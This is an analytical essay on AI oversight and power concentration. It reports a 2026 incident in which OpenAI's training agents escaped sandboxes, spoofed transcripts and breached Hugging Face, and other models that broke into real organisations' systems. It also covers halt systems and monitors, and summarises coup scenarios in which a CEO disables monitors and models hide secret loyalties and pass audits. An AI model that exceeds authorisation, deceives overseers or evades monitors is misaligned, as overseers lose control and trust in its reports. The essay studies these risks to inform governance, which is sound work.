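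On 20 September a model in training used a configuration mistake to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. When training resumed on 1 October, the models had no live internet access.

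OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month. According to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed what users had authorised. These decisions are good evidence that a company can stop itself despite commercial pressure. But OpenAI chose when each pause began and ended, and no outsider had to agree that it was safe to resume.

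### Thirty-five seconds and an hour

Control Room, the central halting system that OpenAI described in November, gives every research job an identity number. Each time a job requests output from a model, the software checks that the job's number is still valid. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that a halt can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room itself fails, no job gets any output.

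When OpenAI's Control Room halts a job, the rest of the job's software may keep running without the model, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room or said how often anyone has used it to stop a job.

The 35 seconds also exclude the time before anyone orders a halt. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff then have the 30 minutes described earlier to show that the alert is false. If both steps take the full time, about an hour passes before the model stops.

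An hour would still have helped on 19 July. Staff following the new rule would have paused the tests by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. On 27 June, staff investigated the alert, found that it was genuine and let the test continue, so speed was not the problem. Under the new rule, a genuine alert about a critical security boundary is a reason to pause, even if nobody yet understands what it means. That change of default probably matters more than the 35 seconds.

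OpenAI already had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. Business Today reports that when the company later ran the July activity through an expanded version of the system, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had by then studied the incident closely, and a new kind of misbehaviour may be harder to detect.

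OpenAI wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for anyone. Its monitor, also an AI model, can already order Control Room, the system that halts OpenAI's models, to stop one, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. People would then decide in advance what triggers a shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices move by a preset amount. An overseer who wants influence over an automatic shutdown should ask who sets the trigger and who can disable it.

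### Safety cases

OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent. But in the spring of 2026, a team writing a safety case for the tests that went wrong might have sincerely argued that the agents could not reach the internet or one another, and a reviewer might well have believed it.

A safety case could have been more useful in late May if it had listed those assumptions and named someone to stop the work when one failed. The team that saw agents exchanging messages would then have needed to notice only that the argument for running the test no longer held, even if they didn't understand the whole scheme.

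### What companies have promised in writing

Seven months before the break-in, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers gave a quotation and a reason for each score. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable.

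OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored 90% for having a board committee to oversee risk. Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. There was little oversight below the board either. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Many policies included wording that the company "may consider" a step as important as pausing development, but it was unclear who had the final decision.

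These scores rate documents, and Stelling and colleagues caution that written commitments may not match what a company does. They also caution that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. OpenAI scored 90%, yet the May warning did not reach the people who needed it. A company's practices could also be better than its score if it has not written them down, and it could raise its score by describing what it already does.

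One of the low scores bears directly on the July incident. Most companies scored near zero for commitments to look for risks that nobody had identified before. They prepared for known risks such as biological weapons and hacking, and OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking ability when the agents began to organise themselves. The scores predate OpenAI's 2026 changes, so they are a poor guide to its current rules.

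### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, equal to an employee's, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step. Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and station supervisors inside the laboratories with the power to order a stop. An investigation at OpenAI that summer shows what difference that power could make.

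METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. An overseer who relied on transcripts alone could therefore have been misled.

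But OpenAI decided what the researchers would investigate. Fortune (2026) reported that the company asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That left out the sighting in May, the advice on 27 June and the five and a half hours on 19 July. The best public evidence about who knew what therefore comes from OpenAI. That evidence is detailed and often unflattering to the company, and Platformer noted that no law required OpenAI to publish so much.

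Permanent access would remove some of these limits. An evaluator who had been in the building in May could have asked about the message board without waiting for an invitation. But access does not guarantee understanding, since the leaders who missed the warning were already employees.

METR took no payment for the investigation, according to noze. That protects its independence, but permanent teams in several laboratories would need steadier funding. The shared fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose could provide it, although the companies would still have to agree on who runs the fund and what happens if one stops contributing.

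OpenAI could also ask for redactions. METR wrote that the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but METR would risk its reputation by misleading them. Under the proposal from Rosenbacke and colleagues, the supervisor would read each decision record in full. A company could keep details secret for a stated reason and period, but could not hide a record's existence.

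Overseers differ most in their power to halt a system. METR's researchers arrived after the attack was over and could only explain it. Evaluators with permanent access might warn a company in time, but the company would still decide what to do. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, said in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* that voluntary auditors are "a little bit at the mercy of the company". She wants the law to protect them and the government to at least certify them. OpenAI has backed two California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, which could address part of her concern.

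Rosenbacke and colleagues propose introducing a binding power to stop a laboratory's work in stages. The laboratory would first publish who holds each power. Later, a contract would give an outsider the right to stop its work, and eventually a law would make the arrangement permanent. A supervisor with that right would still have needed someone to tell them about the message board. They could also grow too close to the company, as resident bank examiners sometimes do, or halt something harmless.

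### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each laboratory to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. Outsiders can then see the gap widen if building gets faster and checking does not. The laboratory should say in advance how large a gap it will accept.

The events of 2026 suggest that oversight already lags far behind development. The agents' attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and the outside researchers published their account of that one week on 26 August, 44 days later. OpenAI was ready to consider releasing GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. An overseer who needs six weeks to understand a model would often still be studying one when the next arrived. At the invented company, the published figures would show that checking the model takes two more months, while the executives want it to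 start shaping its successor today.

A company could manipulate the figures. It can shorten the time to check by checking less, or choose whichever start date for building makes the figures look best. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for numbers that somebody else can measure, which would help if an outside evaluator decided when a check was finished. Even then, time spent is a weak measure of quality, because a slow review can miss problems that a good one finds in a week.

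Secrecy is a stronger objection than they acknowledge. They argue that a laboratory would disclose how it governs itself, not what its models can do. But if a company publicly reported that its building time had fallen from six months to six weeks, its competitors would learn that it had found a much faster method. The company could give the supervisor the current figure and publish it some months later, but the public's information would then be months out of date.

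Checking also costs money. OpenAI estimates that its monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the work they check, and its pauses add delays. A company with small profits would find this harder to bear than OpenAI does, and would have more reason to skimp on checks.

If one company pauses, its competitors may carry on. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi judged that Anthropic was in a strong position at the top of the market. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic had agreed to computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. A company with such commitments cannot easily stay idle. OpenAI's experience shows that a leading company can withstand a two-week pause, but a supervisor who ordered a six-month halt at one laboratory would face much stronger resistance.

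Publishing what went wrong can help even if nobody else stops. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The UN panel's summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, says that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every new pattern. The Decoder reported that METR wants all AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's findings. With a shared log, OpenAI's on-call staff might have learned in June whether another company had seen agents behave like theirs.

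## Which designs are easiest to abuse

Earlier warnings and a faster halt would have helped when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-in. These measures help much less when the person directing an AI system is misusing it, because that person can ignore the warnings or switch off the monitors.

The worst case is that someone uses AI to take over a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group, or even one person, could do this in an established democracy. They think the people most likely to do it are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, but they don't say how many of these people would try.

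### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. A third official obeyed, but the public outcry badly damaged Nixon.

Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. They estimate that a leading company could run between a million and ten billion copies by 2030 if such AI used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. Armies and governments would feel pressure to use it because a rival might do so first.

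Human soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, but an AI soldier will refuse only if somebody has trained it to. Whoever decides whose orders AI soldiers follow therefore gains power that thousands of people used to share. A coup would not require automating the whole army. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, because other forces did not step in. After a coup, strikes would lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the new ruler could replace even loyal supporters.

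The argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the paper came out. Much of it also depends on governments and armies giving that AI important jobs.

### Loyalty and access

The first risk factor is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an organisation. An organisation can build such a system without anyone planning a coup. In one of the paper's examples, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers reply that these would harm productivity. The system would later obey an order to build a hidden loyalty into its successor, because doing so may not be illegal.

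A secret loyalty is harder to deal with because the AI appears to serve everyone while working for one person. In 2025, building one into a leading model would have taken a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably have noticed. A chief executive whose AI systems did the research could have them do this work too. Each generation of models could then pass the loyalty to the next, until a compromised model was designing military software. Companies are already handing some of the research to AI systems, though people still supervise it.

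Exclusive access means a few people can use much stronger AI than anyone else. For research, companies train "helpful-only" versions of their models, which do not refuse dangerous requests. An executive could demand unmonitored access to such a version, perhaps citing legal risk, and ask it how to outmanoeuvre the board. A president could make a similar demand on grounds of national security. Exclusive access also worsens the other two dangers, because the AI could advise its user on how to create loyal systems and hide them.

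Davidson and colleagues' risk factors affect each of the four designs compared here differently, but their paper does not rank the designs. A government-run project needs its own row because the state directs the AI instead of regulating it.

| Design | AI openly loyal to the person in charge | Secret loyalties | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single leader | High risk: the leader can order it and nobody can overrule the order | High: the leader controls the staff, permissions and logs that might expose it | High: the leader can demand unrestricted use and deny it to others |
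| Operating team | Moderate: members can refuse, until AI replaces them | Moderate: divided work forces a plotter to recruit others, but the team has the skills and access to do it | Moderate: several people share access, though all have the same employer |
| Oversight committee | Moderate: it can forbid loyalty to an executive, but might want loyalty to itself | Moderate to high: members may see only what the company shows them | Low if it can only refuse proposals; high if it commands the AI |
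| Regulation | Low for a company's leader, whom the law can restrain; higher for a president who controls the regulator | Moderate: officials can compel an audit but need experts to understand it | Moderate: the law can require sharing, or reserve the best models for the state |
| Government project | High if the president or project head has the final say | High if no other developer is capable enough to audit it | High: secrecy gives officials a reason to exclude everyone else |

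### A chief executive takes power

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is a scenario that Kastner (2025) wrote for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It follows the CEO of a fictional company, OpenBrain, who fears that the government is about to push him aside. By July 2027 in the story, copies of a model called Agent-3 do most of the company's software research. The CEO has a private version that never refuses a request and keeps no logs.

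He asks it whether he could make the company's AI secretly loyal to him. It identifies the automated monitors as the main obstacle. In August he pretends to be investigating spies and persuades a few compliant employees to give him extra permissions. He disables some of the monitors, and copies of Agent-3 retrain the company's models. The next model, Agent-4, seems to follow the published rules but serves him.

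The president then creates an oversight committee and takes away the chief executive's special access, but too late to make a difference. Agent-4 frightens ambitious committee members out of seizing power and passes its own loyalty on to Agent-5. Rival companies demand an audit, but Agent-5 recognises the tests and passes them. It later puts hidden flaws in the code for autonomous weapons. The chief executive never needs to use them, because he gains control of the president's advisers and, through them, the president.

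The story assumes that developers can give AI the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check what goals it has. The AI Futures Project admits that these two assumptions are hard to reconcile. Without a reliable check, the chief executive cannot be sure that the AI is loyal to him rather than pretending, which might deter a careful plotter. The story also assumes that one company has a large lead and that a power-hungry person runs it.

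Members of the team put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator in this way at between 2% and 20%, assuming AI itself does not take over. Even 2% would be far too high for a danger this severe, but these are guesses, and their tenfold range mostly reflects how little anyone knows about the risk.

The oversight committee in the story has real voting power but still loses because it is formed a few months too late. If a company waits for a crisis before limiting its leader's access to the AI system, the leader may already have abused that access.

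### When the committee commands the AI

An earlier scenario by the same group, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), includes a committee that succeeds. In the ending written first, companies and countries race and lose control of their AI. In a more hopeful ending, added later, the developers slow down and build a superintelligence that does what a small committee of government officials and company executives wants.

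The committee averts the catastrophe but then controls the most powerful technology in the world. The AI Futures Project later called this extreme concentration of power a "less-than-desirable" part of the ending.

Most of the committees described so far review other people's proposals. If they behave badly, they can block useful work, but they cannot order an army to act. The committee in *AI 2027* gives the orders itself, and once an obedient superintelligence can carry them out, the committee no longer needs officials and soldiers who might refuse. Its members could extend their own terms, choose their successors or tell the AI to ignore a colleague who objects. They check one another only while they disagree, and a majority might have a lot to gain from agreeing.

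In a rough calculation, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) counts the move from one person in charge to a government that represents 100 million people as a gain of eight factors of ten in the number represented. By the same measure, replacing a dictator with a committee of ten gains only one. The measure is crude because it ignores how well anyone is represented. Ten people are also more likely than one to include somebody who will object or talk to a journalist. But having several members does not by itself make a committee safe.

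A committee is safer if it can stop the AI but not direct it. Anthropic's trust is limited in roughly this way, since it chooses directors but cannot run the company. Fixed terms also help, as long as members cannot extend them.

### When a government runs the project

Forethought, a research organisation that also published the paper on coups, considers what would happen if the first project to build AGI advanced so fast that it could dominate the world. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government has an army, can watch what the company does and can take it over by force. Voters can remove a government, which may seem a good reason to give it such power, but nobody inside the country has that much control over a project the government runs itself. Other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips, but both would be dangerous.

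Even so, Forethought concludes that this possibility makes a government-led project preferable to a private one. Companies did not design their boards to govern a country, and an AI aligned to a chief executive could make that person an autocrat. Democracies at least have practice limiting political power. The government would probably step in eventually anyway, and might then set up its project in a hurry.

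The proposal is for a coalition of democracies, so that some members can resist if one becomes authoritarian. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, weighted by size. Equal votes for every country would give each of about 100 small countries at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. The arrangement would expire after a set period, and the members would have to negotiate a new one. The proposal is a work in progress, and it covers only what the danger of an accidental world government implies, leaving out many other considerations.

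Davidson and colleagues are more worried about having a single project at all. If one project is far ahead, nobody outside it has AI good enough to check its models for secret loyalties, and its leaders have no competitive reason to share their best models. The armed forces would also depend on a single supplier, so one hidden flaw could affect every system they use. In one of their scenarios, the head of a US government project makes military AI loyal to himself and surrounds the White House with robots.

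They accept that a single project could reduce racing between companies and better protect models from foreign spies. If a government decides these benefits are worth the risk, they want the legislature and the courts to oversee the project, and several companies to sell access to its models. They also suggest that the legislature approve senior appointments and dismissals. The safety board in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan could not replace these checks, because it would judge only technical safety.

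### What power did to students

How easily a design can be abused matters more because leaders can't be trusted with power. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave students control over other students' money to test how power changes behaviour.

The first experiment had 478 participants from a Swiss business school. The researchers picked 162 of them at random to be leaders, so ambitious people seeking the job could not explain any difference between strong and weak leaders. Each leader had either one follower or three, all in the same room but anonymous. By default, leaders received slightly more than their followers. They could instead take an extra 50 points and reduce their followers' total by 60, which left the group worse off. Half the conditions also offered a greedier option, which gave the leader an extra 150 points and reduced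 the followers' total by 180.

| Leader's power | Estimated chance of choosing a greedy option |
|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% |
| One follower, four options | 59% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% |

In the second experiment, participants first said what a responsible leader should do. Only 3.3% said the leader should choose the greedy option, and the researchers told everyone this result. Then 168 leaders each made 15 decisions in three stages of five. The researchers randomly selected 72 of them to receive two more followers in the second stage and the greedier option in the third.

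Many leaders did not live up to their own standards. Among those who had not endorsed the greedy option beforehand, 81% of leaders whose power grew took a greedy option at least once after the growth began, compared with 53% of those whose power stayed the same. The estimated chance that a leader would be greedy in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then 39% for leaders whose power grew, but stayed at about 14% for the others.

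Bendahan and colleagues also gave the students a personality test. Those who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. Hiring an honest chief executive might therefore not solve the problem. The effect of power was stronger in people with more testosterone, which the researchers measured from saliva but did not alter.

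The experiments have clear limits. The leaders risked no punishment, and their followers could not object. In the three-follower groups, the ordinary greedy option took only 20 points from each follower instead of 60, which may have made it easier to justify. The fourth option was also more lucrative, so those leaders had more temptation as well as more power. The participants were students dividing up to about $98, a very different situation from that of an executive planning to overthrow a government. The results support limiting a leader's discretion, but because every leader decided alone, the experiments cannot show whether a committee would have behaved better.

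### Rivals, armies and factories

A sceptic can accept that power corrupts and still doubt that a few people with an AI system could take over a country. In the LessWrong discussion of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, one commenter guessed that even if secret loyalties made a company's odds of world dictatorship ten times better, it would still be unlikely to succeed because the odds started so low. The commenter had little confidence in this guess, which depended on how hard it is to shift politics by, for example, manipulating social media.

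Competition between developers is the best protection against abuse. As long as several have similarly capable models, those models can check one another and an army can buy from more than one company. By April 2025, three companies had each led a well-known test of scientific knowledge. Davidson and colleagues reply that a small lead could suddenly become a large one. They cite an estimate from Davidson's unpublished work of a 40% chance that the first four months of fully automated AI research would bring three years' worth of progress from better software alone. If that happened, a company four months ahead could briefly have far more capable AI than its competitors.

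Physical limits would also slow a plotter down. Factories and power stations take time to build and are hard to hide, and robots cannot yet replace soldiers. This is a strong objection to the idea that a company could secretly build its own army, which seems to me the least likely route the paper describes.

People could also abuse AI without building new factories. Someone could hack autonomous weapons that an army already owns. A head of state could use AI to prosecute opponents selectively, watch the population and win elections, removing checks on their power one at a time.

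A national government could stop most companies that tried to seize power, if it noticed in time. It offers no such protection against its own leader, who already commands the army, so the sceptical reply is more convincing about chief executives than about presidents.

### Rules, audits and shared access

Several safeguards would be useful even if the danger is small. Developers can publish the rules they train a model to follow, often called a model specification. Davidson and colleagues want several independent parties to see the full rules for models used in AI research or the military, and the public to see a redacted version. Publication alone is not enough, because a company could publish a summary that left out an instruction to ultimately defer to the chief executive, as the AI Futures Project warns. Someone outside the company has to compare the full rules with the public ones and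 test whether the model obeys them.

Auditors checking a model for secret loyalties need to do more than talk to it. In a 2025 experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. The teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Auditors should therefore see the training data, the code and the record of who changed it. They could also keep a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code calculated from its weights, to detect any later tampering.

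Dividing the work among teams makes a secret loyalty harder to insert. One team might write the rules, another turn them into training data and a third train the model. These controls have to apply to the most senior executives, who are best placed to demand an exception.

Sharing access stops one group from having the strongest AI to itself, but how widely to share depends on what the AI can do. Davidson and colleagues would let many people, including opposition parties, use AI that gives strategic advice. They would give hacking tools first to the people who defend important systems, under supervision. They would not share military AI widely, but would have several government bodies oversee it. Every extra user of a dangerous model could leak or misuse it, so a developer may prefer to give nobody access to a version without safeguards, though this works only if the chief executive cannot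 get around the rule.

A determined leader could remove many of these protections, but canceling an audit, rewriting a government contract and overruling the security team would attract attention. Some people might also attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity came along.

### AI that refuses an order

If AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might have refused to help someone gain power illegitimately, developers could train it to refuse in their place. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its model Claude should behave, takes this approach. The January 2026 version tells Claude to refuse such requests from anyone, including Anthropic. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the person to account, and whether they are acting openly.

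Microsoft's draft code of conduct puts more weight on human control. It would require the company's AI never to resist correction or shutdown, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that it also forbids offensive hacking and attempts to evade human oversight. The ban on hacking would block one route to a coup. As of September 2026, Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train its models. It planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year to guide its work from 2027.

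A third approach relies on the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for tell them not to. It pays particular attention to agents that work for governments. An elected legislature has a better claim to set these limits than a company does, and a legal rule leaves less to the AI's own judgment of what is legitimate.

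Some abuses are legal, and a leader with enough power can change the law. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each insist that the other is breaking the law. Davidson and colleagues add that an AI may know little about the situation beyond what its users tell it, and that someone could search for a loophole that would persuade an AI but not a human soldier. Anthropic's test of legitimacy covers more of these cases, but it requires trusting a private company to define the test and its model to apply it.

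### Refusing without resisting

A model can refuse to help an abusive controller without resisting correction. This distinction removes much of the apparent conflict between refusing abusive orders and accepting human control. A soldier can decline to fire on a crowd and still hand over the rifle. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may similarly object openly and decline to help, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape shutdown or retraining.

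An abusive controller can still retrain the model until it stops refusing, or switch to a version that never refuses. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI systems should also alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Anthropic is more cautious, and its constitution for now tells Claude not to report people to outsiders without authorisation. A company could let its AI report to a committee it has chosen in advance, though false alarms would be a nuisance and a clever user might trigger them deliberately.

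Suppose the chief executive of the invented company tells its unreviewed model to make its successor put the chief executive's orders ahead of the board's. A model trained only to obey would do so. If the model is trained to refuse, the chief executive might order the staff to retrain it. The refusal may delay the plan by only a few days if the chief executive can approve the retraining alone. If retraining needs two people's approval and the outside evaluators hold a fingerprint of the original model, the chief executive has to find accomplices and risk discovery.

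A model that resisted retraining would be harder to abuse, but it might also mistake an ordinary change of management for a coup, and then nobody could correct it. With two months of the review left, the company would not know whether it could trust the model's judgement that much.

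## Whom the public would trust

If outside evaluators discover that a chief executive has tampered with a model, their discovery does little good unless directors, officials and the public believe them. A regulator also needs public trust, because a company can more easily defy an agency that most people think is corrupt or incompetent.

### Trusted and trustworthy

People can trust a person or institution that is not trustworthy, meaning one that lacks the competence, honesty or power to do the job. For example, the public might trust a committee of famous scientists even if the company shows the committee nothing useful.

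Surveys measure trust, even when the question is about trustworthiness. In November 2026, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans about the heads of major AI companies. The answers are opinions, mostly from people who have never seen a safety case or a board memo.

Public opinion matters because a design that people reject may not last. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) argues that the public may resist even technically sound oversight if it distrusts the institution in charge. Surveys can help show which designs people would accept and regard as legitimate, but not whether a design would catch a dangerous model.

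### Who should run the most capable systems

In March and April 2025, Sargent and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, asked 2,000 US adults how important it was for a responsible organisation to monitor and oversee AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered 6 or higher, and 48% answered 10.

Respondents then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or "None of the above".

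"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among those who chose a named option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government had moderate support.

Sargent and colleagues treat "None of the above" as having no opinion, but some people who chose it may have distrusted everyone on the list. A May 2026 survey of 1,566 registered voters makes this more plausible. Asked which of eight technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or were unsure, while 10% chose Google, more than any other company. Yet 54% named Google as the company they trusted for online search. The figures come from Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a press release by a consultancy that advises clients on public opinion.

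RAND's second question also combines jobs that the four designs separate. A respondent who wanted a company to operate a model and a public agency to decide when it must stop could give only one answer.

The people who cared most about monitoring leaned towards international control. Each extra point they gave to its importance was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "None of the above", 12% higher odds of choosing the US government and 9% lower odds of choosing private firms. Most respondents also wanted the United States to lead the world in AI, which suggests that many saw no conflict between American leadership and shared control.

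### An experiment in seven countries

A conjoint experiment makes people choose between packages with different amounts of what they want, whereas a poll can let them say they want both safety and innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries.

Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in their purpose (people's safety or innovation), who wrote them (government authorities or technology firms) and where they applied (nationally or internationally). For example, a person might choose between a national safety rule written by a government and an international innovation rule written by technology firms. For each pair, the person picked one proposal and rated both.

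A computer chose each proposal's features at random, so the researchers can measure the effect of one feature by calculating how often people choose proposals that have it. Over thousands of choices, the other features balance out. If the feature makes no difference, people will choose proposals that have it about 50% of the time.

People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They preferred government to company authority, and international to national rules, by only about 3 points each.

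These gaps understate how strongly people preferred one option when the two proposals differed on a feature. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. Without those pairs, safety would have won roughly 60% of the time. The same adjustment gives government about 53%, still close to an even split.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or companies | National or international |
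|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | No significant preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No significant preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No significant preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
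| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |

The experiment is good evidence that people want caution, but weak evidence for any of the four designs. Its questions covered who should develop the rules, not who should run a model or have the power to stop it. Across all countries, people had no clear preference about whether governments or companies should develop the rules for AI at work. Even the less popular features scored above the midpoint when people rated the proposals.

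### Polls with a sponsor

Several groups that want tighter control of AI have commissioned polls. One is the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in developing the most powerful systems. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025), the institute's survey of 2,000 American adults, asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. The top choices were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth.

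The people surveyed had read that advanced AI could bring both great benefits and "extreme risks", and that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within weeks. This helped them understand the question but may have made them more cautious than the general public. Among those who knew least about what AI could already do, technology companies were the most trusted.

The AI Policy Institute, which favours binding safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led standards by 62% to 24%. They also preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, but the wording of that question somewhat favoured mandatory standards. These were presented as a guard against AI that creates bioweapons or escapes human control, while the alternative put all responsibility for illegal activity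 on users.

Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 71% of Americans trust independent experts to govern AI, compared with 61% for technology companies, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. Fathom, a non-profit group, says it takes no money from corporations, but it wants independent experts to have a larger role. Its press release, *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails*, linked the results to state bills that would set up independent verification of AI products.

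Trust in companies also depends on what the survey asks. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly.

The list of options can also determine the winner. The AI Policy Institute's question about who should lead on standards offered only government and companies, so independent experts could not win. A December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters split government into three options, and found that 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The industry came first, but the three government options together had 61%, almost the same as government's share in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

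### When cooperation costs control

Support for international coordination varied with the wording when Fathom asked about it. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), support fell from 47% to 34% when the question said that the United States would have to cede control. Support also differed under other wordings, including one in a May 2026 poll by Fox News (2026).

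| Poll | What people considered | Support for coordination |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Coordinating with allies on standards | 55%, with 26% opposed |
| Fathom | International coordination, with no cost mentioned | 47% |
| Fathom | Coordination that requires the US to cede control | 34% |
| Fathom | A choice between coordination and full US control | 49%, with 41% for US control |
| Fox News | A choice between coordinating and acting independently | 51%, with 49% for independence |

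The drop to 34% is a reason for caution about RAND's result, because RAND did not tell respondents what the United States would give up in a multinational partnership. A partnership that could halt an American training run against Washington's wishes would take away some of the control that many Americans want to keep. Views also differed by party in the Fox News poll, where about six in ten Democrats preferred coordination and six in ten Republicans preferred independence.

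People's support for an option also depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked about a ban on local data centres, using the same wording for the ban but two different alternatives. Support for the ban was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative included safeguards.

### Polls from autumn 2026

By autumn 2026 Americans had read about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and the heads of AI companies were asking for a slowdown. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). But 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

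*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports on an October survey of 2,980 Americans by the University of Southern California. In the survey, 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. On data centres, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest, and 59% did not trust the national government at all to do so. People can evidently want rules from a government they distrust, perhaps because they distrust the companies more, so a low trust score does not mean that the public would reject a regulator.

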